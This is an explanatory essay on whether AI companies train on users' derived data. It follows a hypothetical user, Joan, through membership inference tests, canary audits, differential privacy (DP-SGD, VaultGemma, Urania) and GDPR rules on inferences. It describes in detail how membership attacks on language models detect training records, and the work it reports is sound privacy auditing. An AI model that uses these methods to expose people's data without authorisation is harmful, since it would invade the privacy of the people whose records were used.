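Google could test what its model learns from connected inboxes by including invented users in the training data and checking what the model picks up about them. Joan wants to know whether Google trained on her clinic's email, but she can't run that test or see the training set. An auditor, who needs more than a company's word to check its promise to reduce personal information, has a similar problem. A judge would also want to know how often the evidence is wrong.

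All three might turn to membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in a model's training data.

### How a membership test works

A tester starts with a *signal*, a number that tends to be higher for records the model trained on. A common choice is the probability the model gives to a record's whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The signal is a poor guide by itself, because some texts are easy to predict whether or not a model trained on them. The tester therefore also trains *reference models*, which resemble the target model but have training data that the tester knows. The score is a ratio:

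score = target model's signal ÷ mean signal of the reference models

Suppose that a tester has a summary about Joan, another about a man called Peter Lund, and four reference models. The probabilities below are in trillionths:

| Summary | Target model | Reference models | Mean of references | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan's | 8 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Peter's | 30 | 25, 28, 32, 35 | 30 | 1 |

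The target model gives Peter's summary a higher probability than Joan's, but the reference models do too, so there is no sign that it trained on his. It gives Joan's summary four times the probability that the reference models do, which is some evidence that it trained on hers. The tester then sets a threshold for this ratio, say 3, and counts any record above it as a member of the training set.

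### What a positive result is worth

Researchers often sum up a test by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member outscores a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

A test can have a low AUC and still seriously expose some people. For example, if it always identifies a particular tenth of members but can't tell the rest from non-members, its AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

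A high AUC can also be misleading because it doesn't account for how rare members are. Suppose 1% of candidates are members, and a test flags 10% of members (its true-positive rate) and 0.1% of non-members (its false-positive rate). Among 100,000 candidates, it flags 100 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so about half of its positive results are correct.

The same sum in odds shows what a court would need to know:

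odds after a positive result = odds before × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate) = 1/99 × 100 ≈ 1

If the probability that Joan's data was used had already been 50%, based on her settings and chat history, the same positive result would raise it to 99%. A negative result would lower it only to 47%, because the test misses nine in ten people whose data was used. Ordinary evidence about how a company handles data can therefore matter as much as the test.

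### Finding traces in synthetic text

*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) showed that a tester who sees only synthetic text written by a model can sometimes detect whether a particular record was in the model's training data.

They prepared 1,000 canaries for each of two datasets, one of movie review excerpts and one of news articles. A coin flip decided whether each canary went into the training data, and in the main comparison, each included canary appeared 12 times. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, separately on each dataset and had each fine-tuned model write a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The tester had to work out which canaries had been in the training data.

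One signal comes from counting pairs of neighboring words, known as 2-grams. If Joan's summary were the canary, the tester would estimate how likely "clinic" is to follow "kidney" in the synthetic text:

probability = (times "kidney clinic" appears + 1) ÷ (times "kidney" appears + number of different words)

Suppose the text has 20,000 different words and contains "kidney" 40 times. If "clinic" follows "kidney" nine times, the probability that "clinic" comes next is (9 + 1)/(40 + 20,000), or about 0.0005. If "clinic" never follows it, the probability is a tenth of that, because the tester adds 1 to each pair's count to avoid zeros. The tester multiplies the probabilities for every pair of consecutive words in the canary, then divides the product by the mean result for synthetic text from four reference models.

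For the other signals, the tester finds the 25 synthetic texts most similar to the canary, judged by shared words or by meaning, and averages their similarity to it.

Meeus and colleagues report that their tests on synthetic text reached an AUC of up to 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news. Their detailed results include slightly higher scores, up to 0.74 and 0.68, for canaries that were ordinary reviews and articles. Tests based on word pairs worked better than those based on similarity, which never scored above 0.61.

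Tests on the fine-tuned model itself had AUCs of 0.91 or more. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text. With false positives held to 1%, the gap between the two tests depended heavily on which canaries were used. The test on the model detected 14.8% of the ordinary review canaries, and the test on the synthetic text detected 10.4%. For the ordinary news canaries, the figures were 94.1% and 5.0%.

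Nobody could have found these traces by reading the synthetic text. In one set of 50-word canaries, an average of 29.6 word pairs from each canary appeared in the synthetic text when the model had trained on that canary, compared with 28.0 when it had not. Runs of eight words almost never appeared. If a company trained a model on Joan's email and published the model's synthetic text, she could search that text for her own sentences and find none.

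### Ordinary beginnings and unusual endings

Auditors who test a model directly usually plant bizarre canaries, because a model has to memorize a surprising text to predict it well. Meeus and colleagues found that as canaries became stranger, tests on the model kept improving, but tests that used only its synthetic text eventually did no better than guessing. The model had memorized the canaries but was unlikely to produce one when asked for a movie review.

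The researchers therefore tried canaries that begin like a normal record and end strangely. A clinic might plant "We have moved your appointment to Thursday, so please bring the lighthouse committee's walnuts." The model is likely to begin a message with the first few words, so the strange ending can influence what it writes next.

For the reviews, the AUC was 0.67 with no ordinary beginning, 0.76 with a 30-word one, and 0.74 for canaries that were ordinary throughout. For the news, a 20-word beginning gave the best result (0.72), but a 10-word beginning did worse than none. The design seems to help a little, and finding the best length takes trial and error.

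These tests suit an auditor inside a company better than they suit Joan, because the tester knew the rest of the private dataset, the training procedure, the prompts and the settings used to generate text.

### Telling leaks from coincidences

The model in *The Canary's Echo* generated text from what it had stored in its weights. Gemini has Joan's email in its context window when it writes the summary, so it has more to copy from. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) audited a case closer to Gemini's in *Phantoms and Disclosures*.

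The researchers, who work at Google, start from the problem that a match isn't always a leak. If synthetic text contains a real person's telephone number, the system may have copied it, or it may have produced a plausible number that happens to be someone's. They call a match with a record that the system never used a *phantom disclosure*. Their audit estimates how many to expect:

1. Flip a coin for each record to put it in a training half or a held-out half.
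2. Generate synthetic text from the training half only.
3. List details that appear in just one person's records, such as a telephone number.
4. Count how many such details from each half turn up in the synthetic text.

For a small Gemma model fine-tuned on invented financial documents, 763 personal details matched the source records, 492 from the training half and 271 from the held-out half. The halves are about the same size, so the matches would split about evenly if training on a record made no difference. The 271 held-out matches are coincidences, and a similar number of the training matches probably are too, which leaves roughly 220 that training explains.

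The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite records one at a time, telling it not to copy exact sentences and to leave out personal information. The table shows the results for all six datasets. The last two columns compare a test based on similarity of meaning with the word-pair test from *The Canary's Echo*.

| Records rewritten | Personal details matched: training half / held-out half | AUC, meaning | AUC, word pairs |
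|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn job postings | 116 / 5 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Invented people's online posts | 37 / 2 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Invented financial documents | 17 / 14 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Invented personal profiles | 1 / 1 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| New York Times reader comments | none reported | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Tweets | none reported | 0.86 | 0.51 |

The job postings show a clear leak, despite the instructions. The reader comments are more worrying for someone like Joan, because a scrubber would have found almost nothing to remove. One reader had complained that soccer's governing body would never void championships won by clubs owned by cocaine traffickers. The rewrite changed most of the wording but kept the complaint, the mention of traffickers and the names of the clubs.

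The 0.93 for the test by meaning covers only the 5% of records least like any others, so it describes people with unusual things to say. The word-pair test was scored on planted canaries, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Still, it makes sense that meaning works better here and word pairs worked better for Meeus and colleagues. A rewrite of one record keeps its meaning but changes its words, while a model generating text from its weights blends thousands of records and leaves only slight changes in which words appear together.

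Google could use this audit to check its filter by comparing filtered summaries with the emails behind them and with emails it had held back. It wouldn't need canaries, reference models or access to the model's weights. But it would need to control which emails are summarized and which are held back, so an outsider couldn't run the audit. A clean result wouldn't prove that the summaries are safe, since the audit finds only the kinds of leak that the auditor looks for.

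### How well the tests work on large models

If Joan wants to test Gemini itself, the evidence is discouraging. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models to make one of the best known tests as strong as they could. When they trained target models of up to a billion weights in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, making two passes through half as much data raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Fine-tuning often repeats its data, so it may make people easier to detect.

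*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests for whether a text was in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion weights. The developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes that data. The best AUC, averaged over model sizes and stages of training, was 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two tests reached it. One of them, among the simplest of the 18, compares how well the model predicts a text with how far zlib, a file-compression program, can shrink it.

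Some kinds of data were much easier to detect. The more effective tests averaged 0.86 on math problems written for datasets, but only 0.62 and 0.50 on two sets of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Joan's chats with Gemini are more like those conversations than the math problems.

Shi and colleagues also show why older studies often reported better results. If members and non-members differ in date, quality or vocabulary, a test can detect that difference instead of membership. When the researchers stopped matching the two groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, some rising and others falling.

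Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) designed the most careful experiment, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, to avoid this problem. They repeated a late stage of training for the OLMo 2 model with a billion weights. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar type, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The institute's original model had seen the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions, so it served as a nearly perfect reference.

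Training a model once on a new document raised the probability it assigned to the document's tokens by about 2% on average. A test based on this increase had an AUC of 0.77, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents, or 8.8% with a refined score. If 0.2% of candidate documents had been in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 documents the basic test flagged at that rate would be false alarms.

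Three of their other findings bear on Joan's case:

- **Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect.** With a threshold set for each type of document, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. A summary of an appointment is also short and formulaic.
- **Repetition helped a lot.** For scientific papers, the share caught rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The figures for repeated papers rest on only about 100 pairs each, and the copies were identical, whereas Gemini's summaries of one email would vary.
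- **Later training didn't erase the evidence.** After the full post-training process, 89% of the average effect remained.

It was far easier to show that the model had trained on a collection. Thirteen pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier version of the model, which an outsider is more likely to have.

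Such a test also needs to compare the text in question with text of the same kind that the model didn't train on. Training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting other scientific papers, and this effect was larger than that of having seen a particular paper. When the researchers compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 papers they had never inserted into the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Similarly, a model trained on other patients' clinic reminders might predict Joan's unusually well without having trained on hers.

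### Machine-written text can set off a false alarm

Derived data poses a further problem for detection because a model wrote it. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) found that most of the membership tests they tried misclassify machine-written text as training data.

Researchers tested whether the loss of GPT-Neo, an older open model, could distinguish Wikipedia articles in its training data from articles outside it. The test had an AUC of 0.66 when people had written the outside articles. When the researchers kept the opening of each outside article and had Llama 3.1 write the rest, the AUC fell to 0.20. In four out of five comparisons, the test rated the new text as more likely to be training data than an article the model had trained on, even though the new text could not have been in the training data. Text from GPT-3.5 had a similar but weaker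 effect.

The likely reason is that language models tend to write text to which other language models also assign high probability. Gemini's summary of Joan's email would score highly on many models, including ones that had never trained on it. Her expert could mistake that high score for evidence of training if they compared the summary with emails written by people.

Naseh and Mireshghallah single out the zlib test as an exception because its AUC stayed above 0.5. But its AUC rose as high as 0.96 on the Wikipedia articles, from 0.62 with human-written non-members. This suggests that the test was also separating people's writing from machines', but in the opposite direction. A test with a reference model was less affected by Llama 3.1's text (0.59, compared with 0.61 for human writing), although it failed badly when GPT-Neo had written the text itself. The safest comparison is with summaries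 that the same assistant wrote, in the same way, from emails that the company didn't train on, which Google could supply but Joan couldn't.

### Which text to test

Joan has the clinic's email, but the model may have trained only on a summary of it, or on the inference that she has kidney disease. Testing the email would then miss most of the evidence. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers into training data as LaTeX, the code many scientists write in, then tested them again using text taken from the PDFs. Only about 35% of the effect remained, though the estimate is rough. A summary differs from an email much more than a paper's PDF text differs from its LaTeX.

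Two other studies seem to show that detection can survive rewording, but both have limitations. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that loses little accuracy when the tester has only a paraphrase of the training text. However, the benchmark's training texts date from before 2017 and its comparison texts from after 2023, so the test could succeed by detecting differences between the periods that remain after paraphrasing. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a test on a medical model had an AUC of 0.54 with either the exact records or paraphrases. Since guessing would give 0.5, paraphrasing had little room to lower the score.

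Gemini's answer is a better candidate than the email. Joan can copy it from her chat history, and Google says it trains on such answers. But Google's filter may have changed the answer before training, and she can't see the summary or all of the reasoning behind the answer.

To test the inference, Joan could check whether the model finds "kidney disease" more probable after her name than "heart disease" or "asthma", and whether the same is true of other names. If only her name has this effect, that would suggest the model links her to the illness, but it wouldn't show how the model learned the link. The link might come from her brother's emails or a public fundraising page. A false inference could be better evidence that her data was used, since fewer other sources would contain it. For example, if Joan is only being assessed as a donor, few people would have written that she is ill.

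Joan should also run the test from an account with no connection to her data. If she asks Gemini about the clinic from her own account and it answers correctly, it has probably just looked up the email. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) shows that membership tests can detect records that an application has only retrieved into the context window.

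### What outsiders can show, and what only the company can

| What someone wants to show | Outsider | Company |
|---|---|---|
| The filter leaves identifying details in summaries | No, without access to the summaries | Yes, by comparing them with used and held-back emails |
| The company trains on a certain kind of data | Possibly, with many planted canaries | Yes, from its records |
| The model trained on Joan's data | Seldom with useful certainty | Yes, if it can still find her records |
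| The model did not train on Joan's data | No | Only with complete records |

Planting canaries is the most promising method for outsiders, because they can choose the canaries at random. Joan could draw "pewter heron" at random from 10,000 similar phrases and email herself a notice: "We have moved your appointment to Friday. Please bring the pewter heron." She could then ask Gemini several times what to bring. The ordinary first sentence should make the email more likely to be retrieved and summarized, and a filter for names and numbers probably would not remove "pewter heron."

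When a new model comes out, she compares the probability it gives her phrase with the probabilities it gives the other 9,999. If the model never trained on her phrase, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking that phrase first. She needs no reference models or matched non-members, because the phrases she didn't draw serve as the comparison.

The test would probably still fail for one person. Google might not select Joan's chats for training, and training on them only a few times would leave little trace. Chat apps also don't display the probabilities she needs, although some developer interfaces do.

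A group would have a better chance than one person of detecting that its data was used. For example, 50 people could each toss a coin to choose between two phrases and include the chosen phrase in their data. If a later model assigned a higher probability to the chosen phrase in 35 of the 50 cases, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be about 1 in 300 if their data had not been used in training.

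For Google, this would only confirm what the company already states on its help pages. It would be more useful for checking OpenAI's promise not to train on data from a connected Gmail account unless the data appears in ChatGPT's reply. The group would need phrases that ChatGPT retrieves but doesn't repeat.

A court could order the company to help with stronger tests. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the version of a model from just before fine-tuning as the reference, and only Google has that version of Gemini. An expert could also measure how often a test fails when the claimant has only the original text. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) describes a way to do this by fine-tuning a stand-in for the defendant's model on paraphrases of known documents, then testing it with the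 originals.

The company can also search its training data instead of inferring whether a person's data was used. If it has separated the training records from users' accounts, it has to search by content. A search for "Marlow Street Kidney Clinic" would find a summary that names the clinic but miss one in which a filter had changed the name. The filter would protect Joan's privacy, but it would also make it harder for her to prove that Google used her email.

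## What differential privacy guarantees and what it costs

Joan can seldom prove that a model trained on her data. A company could turn that difficulty into a promise by training its models so that no membership test, including tests nobody has invented yet, works well on anyone. *Differential privacy* is the standard way to make such a promise precise. It is a property of a procedure, such as a training run, so nobody can confirm it from the finished model alone.

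### The definition and what epsilon means

Take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that only one of them contains Joan's record. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of training sets that differ in one record, and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*] + δ

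Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, suggests a δ of about 1/*n*^1.1 for *n* records, or about one in four million for a million records. The calculations below ignore δ.

Epsilon limits how much anyone can learn about whether Joan's record was included:

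odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

Someone who starts from even odds can therefore be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure. The last column shows the limit for someone who starts from a 1 in 1,000 chance.

| ε | e^ε | Most certainty possible, from even odds | From 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |
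| 20 | 485 million | over 99.9999% | 99.9998% |

These figures are upper limits that hold even if the guesser knows every other record in the training set and has unlimited computing power, so a real attacker will usually do worse. But at an epsilon of 8, the mathematical guarantee alone no longer rules out the guesser being nearly certain.

### One record or one person

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a record. In most research on private text, a record is a single training example, and this choice can remove much of the protection for derived data.

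Suppose Joan's emails and questions have produced 20 training examples, and the company trains with an epsilon of 1 per example. Removing one example can change the probability of a result by up to a factor of e, so removing all 20 can change it by up to a factor of e^20. The epsilon for Joan as a person is therefore 20, and the company could truthfully advertise an epsilon of 1 while guaranteeing her almost nothing. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that users who contribute more records get weaker protection, so the people who rely on the assistant most would have the weakest guarantee.

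The company can instead protect each user as a unit, for example by capping the number of examples per person. With a cap of 20, the simple sum requires an epsilon of 0.05 per example to give each user an epsilon of 1, which means adding a lot of noise. If the company keeps only one example per person, it can use an epsilon of 1 directly but discards most of its data. Better accounting methods give tighter bounds than the simple sum, and some versions of private training handle all of a user's examples together.

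Either way, the company has to know which user each example came from. If it disconnects summaries from accounts too early, it can no longer count how many are Joan's. Google says it may apply techniques "like differential privacy" but gives neither an epsilon nor a unit, so Joan can't tell how well she is protected.

### Adding noise to training

The usual method for training a model privately is *DP-SGD*, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes how training uses the *gradient*, the list of rates of change that determines how far to nudge each weight:

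1. Pick a batch of examples at random.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is greater than a limit *C*, shrink it to *C*.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to *C*, and divide by the batch size.
5. Update the weights with the result.
6. Account for the privacy cost of this step, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

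Suppose *C* is 1 and a summary of Joan's appointment is so unusual that its gradient has length 5. Clipping shrinks the gradient to length 1, so including her summary can change the total by at most 1, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. If thousands of examples show an assistant searching a calendar before it answers, their gradients point the same way and add up to far more than the noise. The model can therefore learn to search the calendar without learning that Joan's appointment is on March 18.

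Mistakes in the privacy accounting can weaken the guarantee unnoticed. Many programs shuffle the data and work through it in order, but calculate epsilon as if they had drawn each batch at random. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the true epsilon can then be up to four times the stated one.

The method also needs more computing power, because it handles each example's gradient separately and works best with very large batches. The bigger cost is usually in what the model can do. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights that the company trained with DP-SGD from the start, at an epsilon of 2. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and the largest GPT-2, from 2019:

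| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

The developers conclude that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier, though part of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer design. A test on about a million training passages detected no memorization in VaultGemma, even of near-copies, but every ordinary Gemma model showed some.

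VaultGemma's privacy bound of 2 applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, but some documents could appear in the training data up to seven times. Adding the bounds for each appearance gives a total of at least 14 for a document that appears seven times.

### What a private model fails to learn

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how much differential privacy reduces factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of them too recent to be in its original training data. They then had the model write those articles from their titles, and used another model to check what share of its claims the real articles supported.

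Before fine-tuning, the share was 32.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8% with an epsilon of 16, and with an epsilon of 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before. The private models made false statements about what they had failed to learn instead of leaving it out.

In a smaller experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Some facts appeared 60 times in each pass. At an epsilon of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts.

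This would be a serious failing in a model that has to answer medical questions from memory. It should matter less for an assistant that looks up facts in a user's inbox, because the model isn't meant to learn details such as Joan's appointment date. Google could also limit the damage by using DP-SGD only when it fine-tunes on users' data. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant loss of what GPT-J had learned in pre-training. But this approach would work only if Google kept users' summaries out of the earlier stages of training.

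### Generating private text first

A company can also apply differential privacy once, to a model used only to generate realistic training examples. It fine-tunes this generator on users' records with DP-SGD, generates synthetic records with it, and then trains the assistant on those in the ordinary way. The guarantee extends to the assistant because of a property called *post-processing*, which means that no further use of a private result can weaken the guarantee unless it draws on the original data again.

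Google's contractors could then read and grade invented conversations instead of real ones. A rewriter can expose Joan with one oversight, but the private generator learns from everyone's records at once, with a limit on how much hers can affect the result.

Ponomareva and colleagues say this approach gives the best text when a company has tens of thousands of records and enough computing power. They describe two alternatives that avoid training on private data:

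- **Private inference** shows real records to an existing model in many separate prompts, then combines the model's predictions for the next token and adds noise. Every token uses up some of the privacy budget. At an epsilon of 10, about 1,000 private records yield only about 25 invented ones of 200 tokens each.
- **Private evolution** starts with invented texts that a model wrote without seeing any private data. Each real record votes for the text most like it. The system adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the winners, has a model write variations on them, and repeats the process.

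Private evolution can work with an epsilon below 1 and few records, but it performs poorly when the private texts are unlike anything in the model's training data. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) compared methods under the same privacy settings, and text from private evolution scored a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over categories) of only about 13% on a test of usefulness.

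Long texts are a problem for all these methods. Most published work produces texts of no more than a few hundred tokens, but a full record of Gemini searching an inbox, reasoning and answering could be much longer.

### Letting phones vote

Apple described a version of this voting in 2025, in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. The emails stay on people's phones:

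1. Apple has a language model write many invented messages, such as "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?"
2. It turns each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents features such as topic and length, and sends the embeddings to some phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
3. Each phone compares them with a few of the owner's recent emails and picks the closest match.
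4. The phone reports its choice with noise, so Apple can estimate which messages are popular but not which one any particular phone chose.
5. Apple uses the popular messages to train or test its models, or writes variations, such as replacing tennis with soccer, and holds another vote.

A simple coin-tossing scheme shows how noisy answers can still be useful. Each phone reports whether its owner has a recent email about a medical appointment. It tosses a coin and reports the true answer on heads. On tails, it tosses again to choose yes or no. A phone with such an email reports yes 75% of the time, and a phone without one reports yes 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1.

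If 2,900 of 10,000 phones report "yes", Apple can work out that about 800 have such an email, because 0.75 × 800 + 0.25 × 9,200 = 2,900. The estimate could easily be off by about 90. Joan's own "yes" would prove very little, but her phone can't keep answering indefinitely, because each answer adds to her epsilon. By simple addition, 20 answers would bring it to about 22.

Apple's account doesn't state the epsilon the company uses. For a related feature that makes custom emoji, Apple says it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

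This method protects Joan from Apple as well as from people who use the finished model. But Apple learns only what kinds of emails people receive, not how an assistant should answer questions about them. A vote on email topics can't replace the prompts, searches and replies that Google wants to train on.

Google has tried something similar for derived data. In Android's Recorder app, a Gemma model labels transcripts inside hardware that even the server's operator can't inspect, and only noisy counts of the labels leave that hardware.

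### Usage reports with a guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to produce reports like Clio's with a formal privacy guarantee. The system, from Google Research, groups similar conversations with a noisy clustering method and drops any group whose size, after noise is added, is too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. A model writes the group's description from those keywords alone, so it can't quote the conversations.

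The epsilons for clustering, group sizes, keywords and building the keyword list add up to 17 at the loosest setting the researchers tested and 5 at the strictest. As the setting tightened, the share of topics the system captured fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of groups from about 3,700 to 300. The strictest setting, which Liu and colleagues label "high privacy", would still allow someone who started from even odds to become 99.3% sure that a particular conversation was included.

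Model judges chose Urania's descriptions over those from a simplified, non-private copy of Clio in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the descriptions are good, because the judges gave both systems' descriptions an average of less than 1.4 out of 5 when scoring them separately.

Urania's guarantee limits the effect of any one conversation, so a sensitive keyword could still appear if it came up in enough conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a Google paper on how people use image generation, overstates the guarantee when it says that it "makes it impossible for the LLM to reveal sensitive data". According to Liu and colleagues, extending the protection to all of a user's conversations remains an open problem.

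### Objections to relying on the guarantee

Critics can point out that the epsilons in use are often too large for the guarantee to mean much. Ponomareva and colleagues call an epsilon of up to 1 strong and up to 10 reasonable, though they also describe 10 as "formally almost vacuous". Above 10, they say, the guarantee is "vacuous" on its own. They add that values of 1 or below are not yet practical for training large language models on text. For the models that matter most to Joan, the available guarantees may therefore be weak.

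Differential privacy also protects a fact less well when it appears in several users' data. If five relatives discuss Neil's dialysis in their own accounts, and the company guarantees an epsilon of 2 per user, the bound for that fact rises to 10. Neil gets this weaker protection even if he has never used the assistant, because the guarantee is defined for each account holder, not for each person they write about.

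No setting of epsilon stops a model from learning to profile people. Differential privacy hides whether Joan's records were in the training set but preserves patterns that hold across many users, such as clues that someone is on dialysis. A model can apply those patterns to Neil without training on anything about him.

This distinction also helps to interpret an apparent failure of private training. Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, report that synthetic data can leak information about training records even when the generator used differential privacy. Their attack groups similar synthetic records, takes the most central one in each group, and counts as successful when that record is close to a real one. But a generator that has learned what typical patients look like will produce records close to many real patients, including some it never trained on. Closeness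 alone therefore doesn't show that the guarantee failed, although it may still let someone draw accurate conclusions about a patient.

### Whether tests can justify cheaper methods

Supporters reply that a large epsilon describes a worst case that no real attacker is likely to achieve. For example, the standard proof assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate version of the model. The experiments support this reply. Trained at an epsilon of 13, GPT-2 failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times per pass, although counting each copy as a separate record and adding up the epsilons gives a bound of 780. DP-SGD at an epsilon of 8 protected even the canaries that Zhao and colleagues had repeated 64 times, though it substantially reduced the model's capabilities.

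That reply also helps the case for alternatives to differential privacy. If a company needs tests to show that an epsilon of 10 is safe in practice, it could use the same tests to support privacy-aware rewriting, which Zhao and colleagues found gave a better balance between privacy and capability. But Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tests and the removal of personal details only as additions to differential privacy, and say that removing details is not enough by itself.

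Their caution makes sense when epsilon is small, because the guarantee then covers even attacks that nobody has tested. This advantage shrinks as epsilon grows, and is practically gone at an epsilon of 20 per user. A company choosing between noise at that level and careful rewriting would have to rely on tests either way, although noise may still protect people when a rewriter misses a detail.

The tests would need to reflect how derived data accumulates. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend repeating each canary at least as many times as any one user can appear in the training set, and perhaps four times as many to check secrets shared by a small group. If Google capped each user at 20 examples, a suitable test would plant an invented patient's appointment 20 times and a family's secret 80 times, varying the wording as its own summaries do.

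## Whether inferences are personal data and consent covers them

Filters and added noise limit what a model can learn about Joan. Privacy law might also let her see what Gemini concluded about her, or stop Google from training on it. Most of these privacy rights cover only *personal data*, so Joan first has to show that the guess about her kidneys counts as personal data, even though a machine wrote it and it may be false. If it does, she can ask what entitled Google to use it.

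The answers depend on where Joan lives. Google doesn't offer Personal Intelligence in the European Economic Area, but its legal notice for Europeans covers requests to fetch emails and photos from connected apps. Suppose she lives in Dublin.

### Whether a guess about Joan is her data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, read those words broadly in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. Opinions count as well as facts if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person.

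Gemini's guess meets that test because its content is about Joan's health. It counts as personal data even if it is wrong. The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data about themselves, which would be pointless if only true statements were personal data.

A company might cite *YS and Others* (2014) to argue that a reasoning trace is not personal data. In that case, people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked for the legal analysis behind the decisions. The Court held that the facts about them in the file were personal data but the analysis was not. The comparison is weak, since the Dutch officials were applying the law to known facts, whereas Gemini's trace produces a new claim about Joan's body.

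The GDPR is stricter about data that reveal health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners. The Court held that the stricter rules applied because a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from a partner's name. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it ruled that these rules apply whether or not the revealed information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the buyer might have wanted them for someone else.

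On this reading, the clinic's email is health data before Gemini infers anything, even if Joan is only a possible donor. Neil's data is harder to classify. Someone could deduce that he is on dialysis from a calendar entry, a sweatshirt receipt and a photo of some gauze together, but if that makes all three health data, almost any inbox is full of it. Once Gemini writes "Neil is on dialysis", that sentence is clearly health data, so turning raw data into an inference can bring it under stricter rules.

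### Records without names, and trained models

Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before contractors review them. Whether such a record is still personal data depends partly on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), an EU agency collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that coded data can be personal for the agency, which has the key, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The agency still had to tell people at the outset who would receive their comments.

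Google is in the same position as the agency. Even if it removes Joan's name from the summary, it could search its mail servers for a kidney clinic appointment moved to 8:40 a.m. on March 18. The summary probably remains personal data for Google as long as it can run that search.

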